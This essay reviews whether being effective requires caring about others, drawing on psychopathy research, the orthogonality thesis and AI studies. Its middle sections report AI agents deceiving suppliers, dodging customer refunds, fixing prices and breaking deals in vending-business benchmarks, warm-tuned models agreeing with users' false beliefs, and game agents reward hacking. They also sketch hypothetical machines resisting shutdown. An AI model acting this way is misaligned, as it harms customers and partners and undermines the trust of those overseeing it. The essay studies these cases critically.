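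*Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021) uses evidence about handedness to test whether psychopathy is a disorder. Left-handedness is more common among people whose brains developed abnormally, so if psychopathy came from abnormal development, psychopaths should be left-handed more often than other people. Across 16 studies, they weren't. This counts against one kind of disorder, but it doesn't show that psychopathy is an adaptation, because psychopaths could be at the far end of normal variation in several traits, with a combination that doesn't benefit them. The rarity of psychopathy doesn't help decide between these explanations, since many harmful conditions are about as rare.

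Even if Mealey's theory is right, it does little to support Thrasymachus. Evolutionary success means leaving descendants, and a man can do that by charming strangers and moving on before they find him out. But Mealey describes sociopaths as impulsive, unreliable and unable to make lasting commitments. A man who keeps leaving children and debts behind would have trouble finding anyone he has left who would help him with a large project.

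## The case that effectiveness and concern are independent

Mealey's sociopaths make poor allies because they are impulsive and unreliable as well as callous. A third group of writers thinks that these faults go together in people because of how human brains work, and that an agent with a different design could be callous without being impulsive or unreliable. On this view, whether an agent needs concern for others depends on how it is built. Most of the argument comes from people who study artificial intelligence (AI), since engineers might build a system that is patient and can plan but has no feeling for others.

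### Any goal with any degree of intelligence

The best-known version of this view is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is useful for any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, because human values are far more complicated.

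Bostrom sees no reason why a highly intelligent agent must care about anyone. He allows a few exceptions to the independence of intelligence and goals. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would still protect its own future, because it can make more paperclips if it survives and keeps wanting to make them. It could therefore be prudent without valuing its survival as an end in itself.

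Psychopaths look like human evidence for the thesis, because many can say what other people consider wrong but aren't moved by it. Robert Hare compared PCL-R scores with results on tests of more than 20 mental abilities. Interpersonal–affective scores, which cover callousness, didn't correlate with ability. Lifestyle–antisocial scores correlated at −.46 with accumulated knowledge, perhaps because impulsive people leave school early. So callous people seem to be about as clever as others. But a high test score doesn't show that someone can pursue a goal for decades, as Cleckley's clever but aimless patient Max illustrates.

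*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis without relying on psychopaths. It argues that extremely intelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could exist, that people who can build a machine as intelligent as a human could give it any of a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they might build. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people move too quickly from "such an agent could exist" to "such an agent is likely". The objection also applies to humans, because people like the callous mathematician may be very rare even though they are possible.

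### Would a clever agent question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. They doubt that it holds for general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

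Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can think about robbing a bank, it is already thinking beyond the board, and they see no good reason why its thinking should stop short of ethics.

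In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that a superintelligence might well have that thought and not act on it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and allows that a superintelligence might also be superb at moral reasoning. A machine could write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could also reconsider that goal, but if it stopped wanting paperclips it would make fewer of them, so by its present standards the change would usually be a mistake. A short summary with the same title gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so he has a reason to keep that goal.

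People sometimes change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. The first is that our truly final goals may be drives such as hunger, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing because it implies that hardly any of the projects to which people devote their lives count as final goals. The better explanation is that programmers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to do whatever earns the most reward, and they can choose almost any reward. Some programs that play video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. They got better at earning points, but nothing in that process led them to revise that goal.

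Dung also considers an argument from moral philosophy, which Olle Häggström set out in 2018. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists accepted or leaned towards the claim that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent the claim that moral judgements motivate. Dung replies that the claim about motivation concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a philosopher who accepts the claim will say that the machine never really judged killing to be wrong, but that doesn't change what the machine does.

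Dung's argument works against the view that intelligence guarantees concern. He leaves open whether an agent could learn to solve a wide range of real problems whatever its goal. Some abilities might develop only in agents that want certain things.

### Whether ethics and intelligence share a root

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suspects that the same general-purpose learning produces both intelligence and ethical sensitivity. To predict the people around them, babies learn to represent what others want and believe, even when it differs from their own wants and beliefs. By three or four, children will challenge an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. On this view, an agent without ethical sensitivity would also be worse at solving other problems, and Railton cites psychopaths' trouble with planning as suggestive evidence.

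This only weakly supports the idea that effective agents need concern for others. Predicting other people requires only cognitive empathy, which a con man has, and Hare's results suggest that callous people do not generally lack mental ability.

Railton is more persuasive about groups. He accepts that Machiavellian people can do well for a long time by taking advantage of others, but they are exploiting a community they could not have built. In trust games, people with high Machiavellianism scores are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that simple economic theory recommends. Railton notes that no known human community mostly plays this way, and that the communities that cooperate best depart from it furthest. He compares a fleet of self-driving cars that pool what they learn about the roads with one in which each car uses its data to gain an advantage over the others. The first fleet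 would learn much faster.

But the cars could pool their data because the company that owns them all programmed them to, without any car caring about another's passengers. Railton doesn't think cooperation requires feelings. Governments and universities make and keep agreements, though they have no emotions. He suggests that a machine could likewise work out what others want and give their goals weight in its own decisions. That would be moral concern without affective empathy, like the surgeon's. So he and Bostrom agree that an effective agent can do without feeling, but Railton doubts whether it can do as well without concern.

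### Why pride carries long plans

If concern and effectiveness can occur separately, we still need to explain why they so often occur together in people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, offers an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system whose rewards include food, warmth and some social pleasures. One social reward, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when other people feel good about us.

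Suppose I am talking to Zoe, and she seems pleased with me. That feels good, so I want to do more of whatever pleased her. According to Byrnes, the effect spreads to situations where Zoe isn't there and I only imagine what she would think. People can therefore take pride in doing the right thing when nobody is watching. He thinks most people feel these small rewards thousands of times a day.

Byrnes believes that these rewards make long plans possible. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying herself already, even though she seems to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit. She is proud of her plan and tells her friends how it is going, or imagines telling them. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor signs up for a chemistry class although the job is 15 years away. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay,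 the job keeps only about a fifth of its value for her now. She has also never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience that it is rewarding. Byrnes concludes that something must reward her now, and that it is almost always approval, real or imagined.

Byrnes finds support in how people react to plans that nobody admires. Some effective altruists take highly paid jobs so they can give the money away. He says most people who hear of this assume the donor really wants the salary and status, because they can't see what else would keep someone going. The practice became more common once a community admired it.

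These are examples rather than experiments, and some have other plausible explanations. The woman saving for a car may simply enjoy picturing herself driving it. Byrnes also says little about solitary obsessions, such as counting blades of grass, which win hardly any approval. But if he is even partly right, long plans depend more on caring what other people think than on caring how they fare. A vain person with no empathic concern would have plenty of this motivation. One commenter on the post said that after he replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character of his choosing, he began to feel proud of doing things for his own benefit, which had almost never happened before.

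### Acting as if you cared

Byrnes doesn't think every possible agent needs such feelings. An ideal planner would be like Hume's sensible knave, with much better judgement. It could get any selfish benefit of approval-seeking by acting as if it wanted approval when that was useful and stopping when it wasn't.

People are poor at this kind of planning, and often fail to do things they know are useful. Byrnes compares concern for approval with pain. People born unable to feel pain are often reckless with their bodies, even though they know that burns and broken bones will harm them later. Someone who wants to fit in for its own sake will sometimes do so when there is nothing to gain, but he avoids the worse mistake of not bothering when he should. Robert Frank's theory of emotions as commitments also depends on what other people can see in us, whereas this argument would apply even if nobody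 could read anyone's face.

A machine that planned better would have less need of the shortcut. Bostrom suggests that an agent whose partners doubt its word could win their trust by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting them inspect its workings to check. Gauthier's self-interested people could not make themselves reliable just by deciding to, but a machine that could rewrite its own goals and prove it had done so might be able to. Such a machine would keep its promises without caring about the people it made them to.

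Many sociopaths are lazy and impulsive, which Byrnes blames on low physiological arousal. Their bodies react weakly to events that would excite or alarm other people, so they get bored easily and look for thrills. He also suspects that low arousal weakens the rewards of sympathy and approval. If so, low arousal would explain their callousness as well as their laziness and impulsiveness, and a machine could be callous without being lazy or impulsive.

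But this explanation is hard to reconcile with his account of long plans. If pride keeps the medical student at her chemistry, people who feel little pride should drift from their plans for that reason too, whatever their level of arousal. Byrnes could reply that the missing motive is a wish for approval rather than concern for anyone's welfare. That seems right, and it fits the earlier suggestion that a callous person with a large ambition would be more like a self-controlled narcissist than like Max. It also means the planning failures of human psychopaths may come partly from a social deficit after all.

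Calculated cooperation has another problem when a whole society relies on it. Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of people want to follow social norms and see others follow them, rather than obeying only when it benefits them, so honest police officers can catch the few corrupt ones. If everyone obeyed only when it benefited them, somebody would have to watch the police, somebody else would have to watch those watchers, and any of them might take a bribe. Byrnes thinks nobody has ever designed rules that would keep such a society stable. This supports Railton's point about Machiavellians. One agent without concern may do very well among people who have it, but many such agents would have to spend much of their effort guarding against each other, unless they could verify each other's promises as Bostrom imagines.

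### Whether planning makes an agent ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes goes further and argues that a very capable AI will lack concern unless someone finds a way to build it in. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He starts with a machine that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science. It could not do this by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

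One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the machine searches for whatever actions will bring about the results it is aiming for. The search has no moral limits unless somebody adds them, which is hard. If the programmers reward the machine when people are happy, it may look for ways to drug them. If they punish it for lying, it may learn only that "it's bad to get caught lying".

The other is imitation. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn first by predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes thinks they get most of their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they copy mostly aren't. But he doubts that imitation can take a machine far beyond what people already know. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands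 of years. To come out with new sciences, he thinks, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, based on what works, and this would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

One commenter objected that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that a model that began by imitating people might keep roughly human goals as it learned to plan. The commenter added that human inventors search for what works and still have social instincts, so a machine that learned to invent as they do might pick up those instincts too. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not at imitating how that person learns something new. In a discussion of his earlier post, another commenter thought that engineers could go on building capable systems without making them pursue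 a goal regardless of the consequences, since they seem to be doing so now. Byrnes answered that the only known way to make a program superhuman at Go produces that kind of single-minded system.

The human example counts against any claim that great achievements require ruthlessness, but Byrnes doesn't make that claim. He says that evolution "did go out of its way to make humans non-ruthless", and that programmers might manage something similar. His argument is about what happens if they don't. It supports the orthogonality thesis in both directions, because a powerful planner could be ruthless, or could care about others if someone knew how to make it care. Experiments would be needed to find out whether caring made it less effective.

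### Adventure games that reward harm

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues tested AI agents on a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which they made from 134 text adventure games. In these games the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The researchers scored agents on how many of a game's goals they achieved and on how often they deceived, harmed or sought power over people.

Agents trained only to earn points tended to behave worse. To reduce the harm, the researchers told language models to behave morally and gave the trained agents an "artificial conscience", which made them less likely to choose harmful actions. Both methods worked but usually lowered the agents' scores, though some agents did fairly well on both points and behavior.

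The instruction to behave morally gave the agent a rule to follow rather than concern for others. The artificial conscience was a little closer to concern because it changed what the agent preferred. But it worked by recognising types of harmful action, without considering how the characters fared. The games are also a poor guide to whether bad conduct succeeds in life, since a game's writer decides whether a thief gets caught and may reward a betrayal because it makes a better story. The language models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the study is mainly useful as an early demonstration that researchers can measure success and decency separately.

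### A year of selling snacks

A newer test comes closer to a long-run project. According to Epoch AI, each model in *Vending-Bench 2* runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs designed the benchmark to test whether a model can stay coherent and profitable over a long period, but its results have also revealed a good deal about the models' honesty.

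TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals. It avoided paying refunds, and at the end of the year it listed this among its successful strategies, with savings of "hundreds of dollars". Claude World, a website about the model, adds that Claude falsely told one supplier it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and got a 40 per cent discount. It ordered from that supplier only once more, so the lie may not have saved it much.

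In a version with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. The cartel resembled Socrates's band of thieves, except that Opus 4.6 was also willing to cheat its accomplices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that, among later models, Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up deceptive negotiation but Claude Fable 5 went back to it. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

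In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in a vending simulation against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others. Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It finished with a record average of $11,182.

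The most dishonest model therefore made the most money, but this doesn't show that dishonesty was the reason. Opus 5 may also have been better at choosing stock and setting prices. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too and earned less. The tests compared different models and didn't vary concern, rules or tone within any one model. To measure how honesty affects profit, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a commitment to honesty.

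The simulation also made cheating unusually safe. As TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out, nobody stopped the model, and a simulation doesn't prove that it would do the same in a live business. In most countries, a real company that fixed prices would risk heavy fines. The simulated business also closes after a year, so cheats have less to lose as the end approaches, and pseudonyms protect their reputations. An agent with a thirty-year project would have much more to lose by cheating.

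Breaking an agreement also doesn't always show a lack of concern. Opus 5 secretly undercut its partners in a price-fixing deal, which was dishonest towards them but good for people buying drinks. The refunds are a clearer example of a lack of concern, because the customers lost their money.

The results fit poorly with one part of Byrnes's argument, since language models that began by imitating people behaved quite ruthlessly. Reinforcement learning may have made them more like the planners he fears, or they may have been imitating ruthless business people. The changes between models fit the orthogonality thesis better. Honesty improved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and then got worse in Fable 5, a later model from the same company, so it doesn't seem to rise or fall automatically as models become more capable.

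### Warm words and wrong answers

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that making a model sound caring can make it less useful. They further trained five language models on answers they had rewritten in a warmer style. The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on some tasks. They were more likely to give bad medical advice, repeat conspiracy theories and agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models the researchers trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals, so the extra training alone didn't cause the added mistakes.

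The researchers changed only the models' tone, so this result doesn't show that empathy gets in the way. Someone who really cared about a frightened patient would want her to have the right diagnosis. The warmer models seem to have learned from how people talk when comforting someone, which often includes agreeing with them. In Byrnes's terms, they behaved more like an agent that wants approval than one that wants people to do well. The tests also scored each answer separately, so bad advice had no later consequences for a model, whereas a doctor who comforted her patients with false diagnoses would eventually lose their trust.

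## Whether concern for others and concern for one's own future share a root

Psychopaths often neglect their own interests as badly as other people's. Wonderly retells Robert Hare's story of a man who stopped to buy beer on his way to a party and realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk home for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. He gave no thought to the attendant and risked years in prison himself.

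If the same defect causes both callousness and imprudence, an agent that cares for nobody will tend to be bad at looking after its own future. If they have separate causes, a callous agent could be as patient as anyone else.

### Nagel's parallel

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that prudence and concern for others have the same structure. Suppose a woman knows she will be in Rome in six weeks and will need to speak Italian there. She has a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. Nagel thinks people who deny this fail to see the present as one time among others that are equally real. He thinks people who see no reason to relieve a stranger's pain make a similar mistake, because they fail to see themselves as one person among others who are equally real.

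On Nagel's view, a prudent egoist is inconsistent because he gives weight to his own interests at other times but none to other people's interests. The egoist can reply that he will suffer tomorrow's hangover himself but will never suffer anyone else's. Philosophers still dispute whether that justifies treating the two cases differently. The dispute hardly matters for effectiveness, because Nagel's claim is about what reasons people have. An egoist could be mistaken about his reasons and still save carefully, keep his health and finish what he started.

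The parallel would matter more if caring about one's own future and caring about others depended on the same psychological capacity. Several philosophers have looked for evidence of this in psychopaths.

### Watson on stepping back from impulses

*Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (Watson, 2013) explores the idea that psychopaths lack "critical distance" from their own impulses, which explains why they disregard both morality and their own good. According to Garcia (2022), in *Volitions, préoccupations prudentielles, et réflexivité dans la psychopathie*, Watson reasons that psychopaths do want to live comfortably and stay out of prison, but they act on even trivial criminal impulses when nothing very tempting is at stake. When they get into trouble, they seem to regret it no more than they regret hurting someone else. Watson concludes that they care as little about their present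 as about their future.

His argument works only if psychopaths really are imprudent, prudence and regard for others both require people to step back from what they want at the moment, and psychopaths are unable to do that.

Some evidence that psychopathic people are imprudent comes from the Iowa gambling task, a card game in which some decks pay well at once but lose money over time. According to Garcia, psychopathic participants choose those decks more often than other people do and end up with heavy losses. But poor planning already counts towards a high PCL-R score, so this evidence is partly circular.

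Prudence requires some distance from one's impulses. Going to the dentist, for example, means setting aside a strong wish to stay at home. Concern for others doesn't always require that distance, since a father who picks up his crying baby without thinking is acting on a kind impulse. Someone with warm impulses and no distance from them would be generous but unreliable, and often short of money. So a lack of distance may explain why psychopaths don't restrain their harmful impulses, but it doesn't explain why they have so few kind ones.

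Watson could reply that a kind impulse isn't the same as moral regard. The father might put the baby down as soon as he got bored, whereas someone with moral concern would see the baby's needs as a reason to stay. This is a good reply about moral concern, but psychopaths also lack warmth, and Watson would need a second explanation for that.

Garcia doubts that psychopaths are unable to step back, and thinks they may just have little inclination to. He compares them to what Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", someone who can reason well about how to get what he wants, but doesn't care which of his desires moves him and never asks himself how he ought to live. Garcia argues that people who never ask what they want from the future have no occasion to worry about it. He traces this lack of reflection to psychopaths' impoverished emotional lives. This fits Cleckley's patients, but it would make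 the shared root a general lack of feeling, which someone indifferent only to people wouldn't have.

### Kennett and Levy on living in the present

Wonderly reports that the philosopher Jeanette Kennett considers psychopaths rational only in the short term. A psychopath might decide in the morning to become a professional athlete and in the afternoon to become a doctor, without training for either. Kennett and Steve Matthews argue that people need the same mental capacities to act coherently over time and to respond to moral claims. Their evidence is that children begin to reflect on their reasons and control themselves at around the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. This is weak evidence, because many unrelated abilities, such as pedaling a tricycle, also develop at around age three.

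Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, suggests that the missing capacity is mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. Most animals never need to plan more than a few hours ahead, so humans needed some way to make distant rewards attractive. Levy thinks that people who vividly picture a future success feel some of the pleasure in advance, which keeps them working on a book or a degree. Imagination plays much the same role in his account as pride does in Byrnes's. One prisoner told Hare that he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Levy thinks these were closer to fantasies than to goals.

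Levy then uses the same deficit to explain part of psychopaths' callousness. Killing a person is worse than killing most animals, he argues, because it cuts short the person's plans. Someone who barely has plans of his own can't fully understand this. Levy quotes a murderer who said his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life", and a man who thought the elderly women he robbed had got their money's worth from his attentions.

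But a man who understood his victims' plans perfectly, and didn't care about them, might say the same thing. The more direct evidence is also weak. Two studies found that psychopaths remember emotional material less well than other people. Levy admits that emotion may not help psychopaths remember the way it helps others, in which case their memories could be normal. Raluca Petrican and Christopher Burris, who were not studying psychopaths, found that people who felt trapped in the present recalled less about their own lives, scored higher on callousness and manipulation, and were more willing to put their own well-being ahead of their partner's.

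Evidence from two other groups counts against a close link between mental time travel and concern for others. In footnotes to his paper on psychopaths, the philosopher Michael Cholbi mentions that people who can no longer relive past events still seem able to respond morally to imaginary situations. Autistic people also tend to have trouble with mental time travel, yet they grieve and care about others.

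Levy concedes that the deficit in mental time travel may occur only in lower-functioning psychopaths. Psychopaths in business, whom Hare and Paul Babiak call "snakes in suits", seem able to follow plans for years, though Levy adds that they may have found some way to compensate. If the deficit is limited to the lower-functioning group, people can be callous without it, so it can't be the general explanation for callousness.

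### Cholbi on grief

Cholbi (2023), in *Empathy and Psychopaths’ Inability to Grieve*, thinks that not caring about the person who died doesn't fully explain why psychopaths seem not to grieve, because grief is largely about what the mourners themselves have lost. People grieve for relatives who they believe are in heaven, and for relatives whose death ended a long and painful illness. Someone whose husband left on a one-way mission into deep space would grieve although nobody had died. So a psychopath whose mother had always supported him could, in principle, feel sorrow at losing her support and worry about how to replace it, without feeling anything for her.

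Since psychopaths apparently don't grieve even in this self-centred way, Cholbi concludes that they lack something else. He calls it exogenous empathy, the ability to relate emotionally to any self other than one's present self, including other people and one's own past and future selves. A psychopath who lacks it will be about as indifferent to himself in ten years as to his neighbour. He has no long-term commitments that another person's death could disrupt, so he has nothing to grieve for.

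The first step has the least evidence behind it. Cholbi acknowledges that there are few systematic studies of how psychopaths grieve. He relies mainly on clinicians' impressions and on a magazine interview with an anonymous psychopath, who couldn't see why people fear death and said, "This moment is all you have". His most vivid case, from Cleckley, is a young man who felt no sorrow after his bomb destroyed an aeroplane with his mother on board. Because he killed her himself, the case is weak evidence of how psychopaths react to losing someone they valued.

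If psychopaths don't grieve, the reason may be that they never form attachments. A man who regarded his mother as a convenience will be annoyed when she dies, but he won't grieve. Cholbi considers this objection and suggests that a lack of exogenous empathy explains both the missing attachments and the missing grief, though he admits this is partly speculation. But a lack of attachment would explain the missing grief by itself, and it wouldn't imply that the man neglects his own future.

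Cholbi also cites evidence that fits poorly with his view. Jean Decety and colleagues found that psychopaths react with distress when they imagine another person's pain as their own, but not when they imagine it as someone else's. If they treated every self except the present one as a stranger, they should have reacted similarly in both cases. Cholbi could answer, perhaps correctly, that pain in the next moment is easier to identify with than poverty in thirty years.

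Cholbi doesn't claim that empathy and prudence always go together. He says that egotists lack empathy for others but have a robust sense of their own future, and that a self-denying saint might care deeply about others and hardly at all about himself. In his view, a lack of exogenous empathy is enough to cause both imprudence and indifference to others, but either can have other causes. This limit is sensible, but it concedes the point that matters most for effectiveness, which is that an agent who cared for nobody else could still plan carefully for its own future, even if Cholbi is right about every psychopath in prison.

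### Attention, fear and impulse

Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, and that this can explain their immorality as well as their lack of feeling can. In Wonderly's summary, they overrate their abilities and find it hard to change course when things go badly. Garcia describes a related theory that once a psychopath fixes on a goal, he stops attending to everything else, including moral rules he could recite at any other time. The robbery for beer fits this theory well, since a man thinking only about beer will overlook both the risk of prison and the harm to the attendant.

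Narrow attention would also be a common cause in one sense, because it makes a person overlook his own interests and other people's at once. But it doesn't require any lack of concern. A mother absorbed in her phone may not notice that her child has fallen over, but she is horrified when she looks up. Psychopaths are seldom horrified afterwards, so while narrow attention could explain much of their recklessness, their callousness needs another explanation.

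Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti think even Maibom goes too far. As Wonderly explains, they reviewed experiments on how psychopaths learn from rewards and punishments and concluded that psychopaths often fail to take in the relevant information. When psychopaths know how to get what they want, nothing stops them from acting on that knowledge. If so, a callous person with a good adviser might make sensible decisions.

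Weak reactions to threats would have a similar effect. People normally hold back when they see a sign of something unpleasant. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (Geurts, von Borries and colleagues, 2022) found that this happened less in violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. Someone who doesn't hold back at such signs may take foolish risks even if he cares about his future. Byrnes's idea that low arousal makes people both callous and reckless would also attribute the connection between callousness and recklessness to human bodies.

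In a 2016 PNAS experiment by Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, participants chose between gambles and then saw what the rejected gamble would have paid. People with high psychopathy scores felt at least as bad as others when they had missed a better result. But they didn't use the prospect of regret to guide their next choices, and those who used it least had been in prison more often. This counts against the claim that psychopaths feel no regret about their own losses. They seem to care about a loss once it has happened but fail to foresee how they will feel, which fits Levy's account better than general indifference to themselves.

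Elsa Ermer and Kent Kiehl reported in 2010 that psychopathic prisoners were worse than others at working out who might be breaking two kinds of rule, those about what people owe in return for a benefit and those about what precautions to take in a dangerous situation. The prisoners did about as well as others with rules that merely described facts. Because they had trouble with both fairness and safety, the result may support a common root, but the study tested reasoning, and people can reason badly about a subject because it has never interested them.

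A separate cause for imprudence would also explain why many imprudent people are not callous. Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Value preference in forensic population*, note that a strong preference for immediate rewards is common in addiction, disordered eating and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. People with these conditions may neglect their own future for years while loving their families. The prison study by Radecki and colleagues also suggests a separate cause, since it linked low empathic concern to the interpersonal–affective factor and not to the impulsive one.

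### Disrupting one brain region

The most direct experimental support for a common root comes from a 2016 study of healthy volunteers. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that helps people see things from someone else's point of view. Scientific American reported that the volunteers then shared less money and more often took a small sum immediately instead of waiting for a larger one. *Thinking about others and the future* reports that they also became worse at setting aside their own viewpoint in a visual test, and that the most self-centred people on that test tended to be the most impatient. Soutschek told the University of Zurich that this region "may represent the own future self like another person".

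Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020) retested the claim about the future with 60 participants in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*. About half received pulses over the same region, and the rest received them over the top of the head as a comparison. Before and after the pulses, everyone chose between 10 Swiss francs today and up to 20 francs after 1 to 180 days. They also judged whether events such as their own wedding lay in the past or the future, either from the present or imagining themselves eight years from now.

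Disrupting the region made people less patient about long delays, but the effect was small (r = 0.23, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). The effect was slightly larger on a broader measure of impatience (r = 0.25) and close to zero on the measure more sensitive to short delays (r = 0.06). The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the p-value for long delays would have been about 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Compared with the comparison group, people who received the pulses also became slower at judging future events relative to past ones. People whose judgements slowed more tended to become more impatient, though the correlation was only 0.17.

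The researchers count this as the third experiment in which disrupting the region made people more impatient, so the effect on patience is probably real. There is less evidence for the link with sharing, because the 2020 participants didn't share any money. A magnetic pulse affects a fairly large patch of brain, and this patch is involved in shifting attention as well as in taking other people's viewpoints. The volunteers may have become selfish and impatient because they found it harder to shift their attention from the money in front of them.

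Even if patience and perspective-taking do share this region, the result is weak evidence about callousness. Taking someone's perspective uses cognitive empathy, which the con man has, so by this argument he should also be good at imagining his own future. If anything, the experiments suggest that an agent with excellent cognitive empathy and no concern for anyone else could be patient.

### How patient are psychopaths?

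Cholbi's theory makes a prediction that researchers can test fairly easily. People who see their future selves as strangers should refuse to wait for a reward that only a stranger will enjoy. Psychologists measure this by asking people to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. They often assume that a reward of size A after a delay D is worth

V = A/(1 + kD)

to the person now. The higher someone's k, the more steeply they discount the future.

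Offenders in general do discount steeply. Sebalo and colleagues reviewed nine comparisons between offenders and other people, and offenders were less willing to wait in seven of them. In a New Zealand study of 133 people, about half of them in prison, non-offenders valued $1,000 now as much as $2,520 in a year, while offenders valued it as much as $8,183 in a year. With the delay measured in years, these figures give a k of about 1.5 for non-offenders and 7.2 for offenders.

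Psychopathy doesn't clearly add to this. In one study, 53 male prisoners chose between a small quantity of cigarettes, cola, pens or chocolate straight away and a larger quantity after six hours, two days or a week. Seventeen of them had primary psychopathy, which combines callousness with low anxiety. According to the table in Sebalo and colleagues' review, these men chose the longest delay more often than the others, but the review's text seems to give the opposite result, so the study is weak evidence. In a study of 158 prisoners, which the reviewers rated as poor in quality, psychopaths with low anxiety took the small immediate reward less often than other prisoners with low anxiety. A study of 45 offenders and 21 other men found no difference between those with psychopathy and the rest.

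In a 2017 study, Hosking and colleagues used a mobile scanner to record brain activity in 49 male prisoners as they chose between sooner and later sums of money. According to *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders*, the nucleus accumbens, which tracks how attractive a reward is, responded more strongly to the value of a reward in men with higher PCL-R scores. In these men, it was also less closely connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to regulate it. Both differences were associated with more convictions.

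Sebalo and colleagues report that the men with higher psychopathy scores were no more impatient in their actual choices, so these brain differences may not explain why psychopaths grab what they want. It is also unclear which psychopathic traits the differences are tied to. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, Hosking and colleagues tied them mainly to interpersonal–affective traits, while other researchers have traced unusual activity in the same reward circuits to impulsive and antisocial traits.

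To find out whether callousness goes with impatience, researchers have to score it separately from the other traits of psychopathy. West, Psederska and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*, with 479 adults in Bulgaria, a little over half of them former drug users. They split psychopathy into four facets and compared each with eight measures of impulsivity. Discounting the future was characteristic of the interpersonal facet, which covers charm, grandiosity and deceit, but not of the affective facet, which covers lack of empathy and remorse and so comes closest to callousness.

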